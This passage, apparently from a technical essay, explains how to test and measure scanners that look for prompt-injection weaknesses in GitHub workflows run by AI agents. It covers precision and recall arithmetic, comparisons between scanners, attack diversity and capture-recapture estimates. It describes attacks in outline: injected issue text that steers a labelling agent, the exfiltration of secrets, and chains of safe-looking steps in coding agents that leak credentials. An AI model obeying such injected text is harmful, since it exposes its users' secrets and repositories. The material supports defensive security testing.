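Removing the injected text removes both the request for the label and any mention of it, so the agent might have applied "safety-check" merely because the words appeared in the issue. A third group of runs can test this with an issue that mentions the label in passing but doesn't ask for it. If the agent applies the label just as often in this group, an outsider can still influence the workflow, but the agent is probably misclassifying the issue rather than obeying an instruction, and the maintainers would need a different fix.

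Some effects take far fewer runs to confirm, because no ordinary bug report would cause them. A single delivery of a planted token to an outside address is strong evidence once the tester has ruled out the scanner as the sender. A few clean runs are still worthwhile, because the token may appear in their job logs too. In that case the workflow is leaking secrets without any attack. The maintainers will want to know about the leak, but it doesn't confirm the injection.

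### Rerunning the winning attack

The comparison assumes that the tester chose the attack before seeing the results. If the tester searched through many versions and picked the best one, even a useless attack can look effective.

If the labelling agent applies "safety-check" to 10% of these issues whatever the text says, a single version of the attack has about a 4% chance of getting the label in at least five of 20 runs. If the tester tries 20 versions, the chance that at least one does so is about 59%. Clean runs would often reveal this error, but there is a 12% chance that 20 clean runs would contain no wrong label.

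The tester should therefore repeat the comparison for the winning text, with 20 new attack runs and 20 new clean runs, and count only those.

### Why false confirmations add up

A low false-positive rate can still produce many false confirmations if few of the candidates are real. Suppose a scanner tests 500 candidates, of which 25 are real weaknesses. It detects 80% of the real ones and falsely confirms 2% of the others. It will confirm about 20 real ones (80% of 25) and 9.5 false ones (2% of 475). Its precision is 20 / 29.5, or 68%, so almost a third of the confirmed findings are false.

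In general, if π is the share of candidates that are real, s is the detection rate and f is the false confirmation rate, then:

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Precision falls quickly as real weaknesses become rarer. If only five of the 500 candidates were real, the same test would confirm four of them and about ten false ones, for a precision of 29%. A success on a low-ranked path therefore needs more checking than one near the top.

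The same calculation shows why AI-Infra-Guard's results look better than they would in many real collections of skills. About 70% of the skills in its test appear to have been bad, and about 7% of GPT 5.5's flags were wrong (a precision of 92.57%). The upper error rate, 18.67%, is the share of clean skills that were flagged, though Help Net Security describes it as close to one flag in five being a waste of time. If only 5% of skills were bad, and each model still flagged the same shares of bad and clean skills, precision would fall to about 22% for GPT 5.5 and about 81% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

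Repeating the test removes most false confirmations if the errors are independent. Of the 20 real weaknesses, 80% pass again, leaving 16, while only 2% of the 9.5 false confirmations do, leaving about 0.2. Precision rises to about 99%, but the scanner confirms only 16 of the 25 real weaknesses. The four that failed the repeat should stay in the inventory for more testing. In practice, the repeat would probably lose fewer than four, because attacks that worked the first time tend to be the more reliable ones.

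A systematic error doesn't go away with repetition. Suppose five of the 9.5 false confirmations occur because the judge always misreads a certain kind of refusal:

| Test | Real weaknesses confirmed | False confirmations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 20 | 9.5 | 68% |
| One repeat, all errors independent | 16 | 0.2 | 99% |
| One repeat, five errors systematic | 16 | 5.1 | 76% |
| Two repeats, five errors systematic | 12.8 | 5.0 | 72% |

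The second repeat lowers precision because it removes some real weaknesses while the five systematic errors pass every time. A missing guard or a simulated tool that accepts everything would have the same effect. To catch such errors, the repeat has to change whatever might be wrong, for example by using a different judge, restoring the guard or calling the real tool.

Noumi and colleagues make a similar calculation for two judges used in sequence. They assume that 5% of attacks succeed and that a simple phrase-matching scorer detects 90% of the successes but also flags 30% of the failures, so only about 14% of its flags are correct. If a second judge then examines those flags, detecting 85% of the real successes and wrongly passing 10% of the rest, precision rises to 57%. All these rates are assumed, not measured, but the conclusion that a second judge improves precision is convincing.

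The improvement depends on the two judges making different mistakes. Noumi and colleagues warn that two prompts to the same model may fail on the same responses, in which case the second judge adds cost but little information. They recommend a model from another provider, a different kind of evidence or a fixed rule. For attacks on workflows, I would start with different evidence, such as a recorder's log, because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the agent's answer.

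### Three meanings of "confirmed"

Published studies use "confirmed" for quite different kinds of evidence:

| Meaning | What happened | How it can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Manual review | Someone read the workflow and judged that an attack would work | The model may not follow the injected text, or the workflow may not run |
| Execution | Someone ran the attack on a copy and observed the effect | Something else may have caused the effect, or the copy may differ from the real workflow |
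| Maintainer acceptance | The workflow's owner agreed with the report or changed the workflow | The owner may have made a cheap fix without testing the attack |

Wang and colleagues confirmed TaintAWI's 496 weaknesses by manual review. They had also built the scanner, and their review relied on the same assumption that an attacker can steer the model. Their judgements were also not fully independent of each other, because 93 of the reported workflows used the same old GitHub template. A mistake about that template would have affected 18% of the reports. GitHub decided to change the template, which suggests that the reviewers judged it correctly.

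Maintainers' responses provide some outside evidence. Of the 496 weaknesses, other people had already reported 153, and 343 were new. Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 of the new ones, in repositories that had GitHub stars or at least one successful workflow run. For 102 of these, the repository had no private way to report a weakness, so the researchers asked the maintainers to set one up before sharing any details. They formally reported the other 85. By the time of writing, they had received 26 responses, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 cases.

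The 24 consist of 21 fixes and three acceptances. Two of the fixed cases have CVE numbers, which are public identifiers for software vulnerabilities, and seven more cases have one pending. The other two responses, from OpenAI and Google, are listed as "Acknowledged". Google also changed its example workflow after the report, so that label can include a case where the owner acted.

Quoting 24 out of 26 as a 92% success rate for the scanner would be misleading, because maintainers who agree with a report are probably more likely to answer it, and the 187 priority cases came from more active repositories than the rest. Unanswered reports aren't necessarily rejections, either. For more than a month, Cline's maintainers didn't answer adnanthekhan's report of a real weakness.

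Whether a maintainer accepts a finding is also a separate question from whether the attack works in a live run. The maintainer may know about a guard that the testers couldn't see, or may confirm that the agent's job has access to a valuable secret. But adding a caller restriction after reading a report doesn't show that the model would have followed the injected text. The inventory should separately record who reviewed the path, which runs produced the effect and how the owner responded. Readers can then distinguish an attack that succeeded but got no reply from the owner from a finding that the owner fixed but nobody ever ran.

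## Estimating what the scan missed

Careful checking can remove false confirmations from an attack inventory, but it can't add attacks the scan missed. A team can calculate precision from the findings alone. Recall also depends on how many real weaknesses the scanner failed to report, and nobody has a complete list of those for a working system. Teams can estimate the number, but each method covers only certain kinds of misses.

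### Three kinds of miss

| Kind of miss | Example in the labelling workflow | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Known class, unmodelled place | The agent reads other issues with a command that the scanner doesn't treat as a source | Another scanner, planted weaknesses |
| Known path, failed attack | The entry about sending out a secret stays "not reproduced", although a better attack would work | A stronger or more varied attacker |
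| Unknown class | The scanner stops at the agent's prompt, so it never lists the label command | Human testers, a published incident |

An unmodelled place usually needs a new entry in a specification, and a failed attack needs more runs or better starting attacks. An unknown class is harder to fix, because someone has to notice it before anyone can write a rule for it.

AgentXploit's benchmark failures included both unreported paths and failed attacks. They couldn't include an unknown class, because the benchmark contains only vulnerabilities that somebody had already described.

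An attacker can miss attacks that would have worked, even after many attempts. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker could use only one technique, which imitates the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could also use this technique, so it missed a working attack in at least 24% of scenarios.

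### A class that four scanners could not report

Wang and colleagues compared TaintAWI with Argus, CodeQL, Prompt Injection Scanner and a set of rules from Aikido on the same 13,392 workflows. Prompt Injection Scanner looks for steps with AI-related keywords and untrusted input, while the Aikido rules mainly look for untrusted text placed directly in a prompt.

| Scanner | Alerts | Confirmed weaknesses covered (of 496) | Prompt-to-agent (of 103) | Prompt-to-script (of 419) |
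|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection Scanner | 2,079 | 78 | 78 | 0 |
| Aikido's rules | 1,658 | 73 | 73 | 0 |
| CodeQL | 1,486 | 76 | 76 | 0 |
| Argus | 831 | 66 | 66 | 0 |
| TaintAWI | 519 | 496 | 103 | 419 |

Each of the four scanners found between 64% and 76% of the weaknesses in which text goes straight into an agent's prompt. None found a weakness in which the text passes through a model's output into a script, not even Prompt Injection Scanner, which raised four times as many alerts as TaintAWI.

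The set-up favours TaintAWI because it scores the tool on its own findings. Argus and CodeQL were bound to score zero, since neither had a rule for following a model's output. Their zeros still show a problem for users, who get hundreds of alerts and no sign that the scanner doesn't check for a whole type of weakness.

To check for weaknesses that TaintAWI had missed, Wang and colleagues manually reviewed 400 alerts that it had not raised, 100 from each of the other scanners. They found 13 real weaknesses. TaintAWI missed these mainly because its specifications of actions were incomplete, it lacked some types of script operation, and its tracing through scripts was limited.

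This sample allows a rough estimate of what TaintAWI missed, though Wang and colleagues don't extrapolate from it. Thirteen in 400 is about 3%. The other scanners flagged about 2,000 to 5,800 workflows that TaintAWI didn't, depending on how much their alerts overlap. At the same rate, those workflows would contain roughly 65 to 190 more weaknesses, which would put TaintAWI's recall at about 70% to 90%.

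That estimate leaves out any vulnerable workflow that none of the five scanners flagged, because the sample included only flagged workflows. The check is particularly weak for prompt-to-script paths, which make up most of TaintAWI's findings. No other scanner checks for them, so a path that TaintAWI missed could enter the sample only if another scanner had flagged the same workflow for a different reason.

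### How much nine workflow scanners differ

Using several scanners helps with conventional weaknesses because their coverage differs so much. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, first posted January 2026) compares nine open-source scanners and sorts their 83 rules into ten classes of weakness, such as injection, excessive permissions and exposed secrets. zizmor has rules for all ten classes, poutine has rules for seven, and four of the scanners cover only one class each.

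Scanners that cover the same class can also disagree widely. These are their injection findings on the same 2,722 workflows from large technology companies:

| Scanner | Injection findings | Workflows affected |
|---|---|---|
| scorecard | 5 | 5 |
| actionlint | 31 | 21 |
| poutine | 107 | 61 |
| semgrep | 255 | 128 |
| zizmor | 1,778 | 432 |

Much of this spread comes from different definitions. zizmor flags almost any value inserted where it might execute, while poutine looks for a few high-risk patterns. Fares and colleagues labelled 54 workflows by hand to see which findings were real. On the seven classes that both scanners cover, zizmor found 59% of the weaknesses with 23% precision, and poutine found 11% with 57% precision.

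So even the broader scanner missed about two in five weaknesses in classes it had rules for. In the 2,722 workflows, poutine reported 121 components with known vulnerabilities, while zizmor reported none despite having a rule for them. A team that judges a scanner's coverage by its list of rules will probably overestimate it.

None of the ten classes concerns language models. Fares and colleagues built the classes from the scanners' own rules, using versions from the first half of 2025, so a weakness that no scanner had a rule for couldn't become a class. Maintainers of five of the scanners agreed with the classification, but that shows only that it describes the scanners well. The reviewers also used these ten classes to label the 54 workflows, so the recall figures leave out any weakness outside them. A team could have run all nine scanners on the labelling workflow without any of them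 applying a rule meant for its path from issue text to label command.

### What benchmarks of known vulnerabilities leave out

A benchmark can measure recall exactly because its builders know the right answers, but it contains only vulnerabilities that someone has already recognised and described. AgentXploit's 72 vulnerabilities come from public reports from 2023 to 2025, so its recall score doesn't account for any class of vulnerability that nobody had identified by then.

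Public reports of a vulnerability may also be in a language model's training data, so the model could recognise the vulnerability rather than find it by analysing the code. Liang and colleagues tested this on 20 of the vulnerabilities. They renamed functions, classes and variables, deleted comments and moved the vulnerable files, then checked that the known exploits still worked. Over three runs, the Analyzer found 71.7% of the paths in the original code and 68.3% in the altered code.

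The small drop suggests that the Analyzer doesn't rely much on names, comments or file locations. It is weaker evidence of how the Analyzer handles unfamiliar weaknesses, because the path from the attacker's input to the dangerous operation stayed the same. The model might also recognise the structure of well-known code under new names. Liang and colleagues did not test larger rewrites, and only five of the 20 vulnerabilities had indirect paths.

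AgentXploit also found eight vulnerabilities that weren't among the benchmark's 72 targets. They were in four projects and included command injection, unauthorised access and insecure configuration. The list of targets was therefore incomplete even for the projects in the benchmark, and a scanner that found every target could still have missed real weaknesses there. All eight vulnerabilities belong to familiar categories, so they don't show whether AgentXploit could find a new category.

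### Many successful attacks from a few techniques

A large set of successful attacks can also have poor coverage. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one that built TaintP2X) studied this by using attacks to train a defence. Developers often collect attacks that work against a model and retrain the model to ignore them. If unfamiliar attacks still succeed against the retrained model, the collection was probably incomplete.

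The researchers ran two automated attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith produced 7,132 successful attacks against the small model Qwen3-4B, and RL-Hammer produced 4,282. The totals against Llama-8B were much closer, at 1,783 and 1,671. The researchers then retrained each model on each tool's successful attacks in two ways, by having it imitate correct behaviour or by rewarding it for such behaviour. They tested the retrained models on 40 other tasks, using three attack methods kept out of training. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful method hijacked. Its last column is for attacks from PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, which rewards the attacker for finding new techniques.

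| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reward | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collections gave a weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. This is limited evidence, because only the first row has a difference of more than two tasks. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already worked against the unprotected Qwen3-4B.

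PIPETTE's results are more convincing because its attacks gave the strongest defence in every row. Its collections were also the largest, with 8,299 attacks against Qwen3-4B and 2,112 against Llama-8B. A large collection is therefore not a disadvantage if the attacks are varied.

This is probably because PISmith and RL-Hammer kept reusing attacks that worked. For example, an attack tool might find that it can tell the agent the user's task is already finished, then do the same on hundreds of tasks. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in the text. The RL-Hammer paper reports that the tool could satisfy such a measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant words.

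He and colleagues instead grouped attacks by how they redirect the agent. A language model then rated from 0 to 1 how well the techniques in each attack collection explained attacks outside it. On Qwen3-4B, the rating for RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.2, while the rating for PIPETTE's reached about 0.6. Nobody has checked these ratings against human judgement, and the researchers don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the weaker defences.

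Damianakis and Psounis report a similar gap with a system called ASPIRE. A search that only refined promising attacks succeeded in 45.5% of tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only explored new attacks succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. Choosing between them by success rate alone would therefore favor the search that found fewer vulnerabilities.

An attack inventory should record which techniques the scanner tried on each path, as well as the number of attempts. AutoPI uses a published list called PIATLAS, which groups techniques by what they change about the injected text, such as its apparent source or the reasons it gives for complying. The version AutoPI uses has 34 techniques in six groups. Common agent benchmarks use only two to four of these groups, so a good result on one benchmark may leave whole groups untested.

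Even a scan that covered the full list would be incomplete. AutoPI tries one technique at a time, but the median hand-written injection combines three, and 34 techniques make 561 pairs. The list also describes only how attackers construct their text, so a scanner could try every technique against the labelling agent without checking what the second job does with the agent's answer.

### Reasonable decisions that combine into a leak

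Some attacks consist of steps that all look safe. Elad Meged, an engineer at the security company Novee, attacked coding agents in the repositories of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, using configurations that the vendors supplied or recommended. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes the general pattern. One part of the system approves a command because it only reads information. A later part publishes the command's output by default, and that output can contain a secret.

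In another case, one step of a workflow saved a file in a shared folder and a later step treated it as trusted. A scanner that checks each step separately could approve every step in such a workflow.

Meged reported several rounds of findings to Anthropic. Each patch fixed a specific vulnerability, but he also learned from it where to look next. By the last round, he could recover secrets without writing anything, leaving logs or connecting to an attacker's server. A live test that counted only deliveries to a recorder would have marked this attack as a failure, although its path might already have been in the inventory.

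Most of this account comes from Meged, who builds automated security testing agents for Novee. The vendors' responses support his findings, since Anthropic paid bounties and Google published an advisory with the highest possible severity score. His broader view that the whole industry shares the same design assumption has less support. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that Meged demonstrated the attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August.

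Meged recommends tracing every place where a later stage with different privileges uses something the agent can influence. In the labelling workflow, this would identify the handover from the job that can only read the repository to the job that can edit issues. A scanner can apply this advice as a rule, but a person had to notice the pattern first.

### Planting weaknesses and withholding a class

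The most direct way to estimate recall is to plant weaknesses in copies of real workflows and count how many the scanner finds. Suppose a team plants 20 weaknesses, and the scanner lists paths for 16 and confirms attacks on 12. It missed four at the reading stage and another four at the attack stage, so both stages need work.

The overall recall is 12 of 20 planted weaknesses, or 60%. If the same scanner confirmed 30 weaknesses in the team's real workflows, the estimated total would be 30 / 0.6 = 50, with 20 missed. With only 20 planted weaknesses, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would put the total between 37 and 83.

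*PI-Hunter* (2026) uses a related method to test a tool that searches for hidden injections. Its experiments place injections in known sources, so they can measure what share of those sources the tool identifies.

Planted weaknesses tend to be too easy to find, especially if the scanner's developers write them. Someone else should choose them and include harder cases, such as a fixed command that runs only when the model answers "approve", or an agent that fetches the attacker's text itself. The team also needs a working exploit for each weakness, because otherwise it may count a harmless one as a miss.

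Withholding a class tests how the scanner handles a class its developers didn't plan for. The team removes every rule, example and attack for that class, finishes building the scanner, then runs it on known cases of the class. TaintAWI's test without its rule for model outputs comes close to this. Without that rule, 393 of the 496 vulnerable workflows would have appeared clean. A scanner that follows fixed rules can hardly do better, because it reports only what its rules describe.

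A scanner that uses a language model might find some examples of a withheld class by reasoning about the code. This is harder to test, because the model may have learned about the class in training, even if the scanner's instructions leave it out. A class that became public after the model's training data ended makes a better test, if the team can find enough examples.

### Human testers and random checks

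Human testers can look for attacks that the scanner has no rule for. They should start without seeing the inventory, because it would draw their attention to the paths it already lists. The team can then compare their findings with the inventory to work out why the scan missed each new attack. If a tester finds an attack on a path marked "not reproduced", the attack stage needs improving. If the inventory has no such path, the problem lies in the tracing or in the scanner's definition of a weakness.

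The testers should be able to follow an attack into other workflows, or they could miss a link like Cline's shared cache. A team with a small testing budget should have them start with its most powerful workflows, even if the scanner found nothing there.

Random tests cover the paths that a scanner listed but ranked too low to attack. In the earlier example, a team with 500 paths tested the top 40 and a random 10 of the other 460. If all ten random attacks fail, the upper limit on the share of low-ranked paths that the same testing could successfully attack is still 26%, or about 117 of the 450 untested ones. If the team instead tests a random 60 and all the attacks fail, the rule of three lowers the limit to about 5%, or about 20 of the 400 left.

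That limit assumes the test detects every real weakness. If it detects only 80% of them, the limit rises to about 6%. Even a very large sample can't include a path that the scanner never listed.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. A team can do the same with two separate searches for weaknesses. Suppose a scanner finds 40 real weaknesses and a group of human testers finds 30, with 20 in both lists. The scanner found 20 of the testers' 30, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the weaknesses, then its 40 findings imply a total of 60:

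N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two lists and m is the number of findings they share. The lists contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different weaknesses, so about 10 are on neither list. With lists this short, the total could plausibly be from 50 to 70.

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. In practice, both searches tend to find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. If the workflows also contained 40 weaknesses of a kind that neither search could detect, the true total would be 100, but the formula would still give 60.

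AgentXploit's test with altered code shows how large this error can be. It paired 60 searches of the original code with 60 searches of the altered code, each for one known vulnerability. The Analyzer succeeded in 43 of the original searches and 41 of the altered ones. It succeeded in both searches in 39 pairs and failed in both in 15. If a team treated these as two independent searches for 60 weaknesses, the formula would give a total of 43 × 41 / 39, or about 45. The two searches had already found 45 between them, so the team would conclude that nothing was left to find, despite the 15 missed in both.

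The two searches should therefore be as different as possible, such as a static scanner and a group of human testers. A team learns very little about what a scanner missed by running the same scanner again. Before estimating, the team also has to remove false findings and match duplicates. If it records the same weakness under two names, the overlap looks too small and the estimate comes out too high. The estimate will also be too high if each search specialises in a different class of weakness, since the two lists will share few findings. It's best to treat the estimate as a rough guide, not as proof that no weaknesses remain.

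### When a clean result expires

A clean result applies to the workflow as it was on the day of the test. Different changes affect different parts of that result:

| Change | What it makes void | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or settings | Failed attacks and estimated success rates | The live attacks |
| New prompt | Failed attacks, and possibly the list of sources | Tracing, then the live attacks |
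| New tool, secret or permission | The ranking, and entries removed as impossible | The whole scan of that workflow |
| Updated action | Its specification and built-in guards | Tracing and the live attacks |
| Wider trigger or caller setting | Guards that depended on who could start the run | The guard check, ranking and affected attacks |
| New script or workflow that uses the agent's output | The list of sinks | Tracing across both workflows, then any new attacks |
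| Fix for a confirmed attack | The old result for that path | The original attack and others with the same root cause |
| Newly published attack class | Any claim that the clean result covers that class | A scan of every workflow with the new rule |

A newer model may be safer against some attacks and more vulnerable to others. Damianakis and Psounis describe a case from Anthropic in which training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted. A team that retested only injections in tool results would have seen only the improvement.

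Many changes also don't appear in the workflow file. The labelling workflow, for example, uses whatever version of the Codex action is current. In Fares and colleagues' hand-labelled sample, 45 of the 54 workflows had at least one dependency that wasn't fixed to an exact version. In March 2025, attackers altered the popular action tj-actions/changed-files. This compromised workflows that used the action, even though nobody had edited them. Rescanning only when the workflow file changes would miss such an update.

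The scanner should therefore store the exact version of every action, the model's name and version, and the full description of each tool. It can compare these with the live workflow every day and repeat the affected stages when something differs. The scanner's own specifications of actions need the same check.

Some providers may update a model without changing its name. To detect this, a team can repeat a small set of attacks every week. Attacks that used to work about half the time are the most useful, because their success rate can rise or fall noticeably. If an attack that succeeded in 10 of 20 runs now succeeds in 18 of 20, something has probably changed, and the team should rerun the attacks that failed before.
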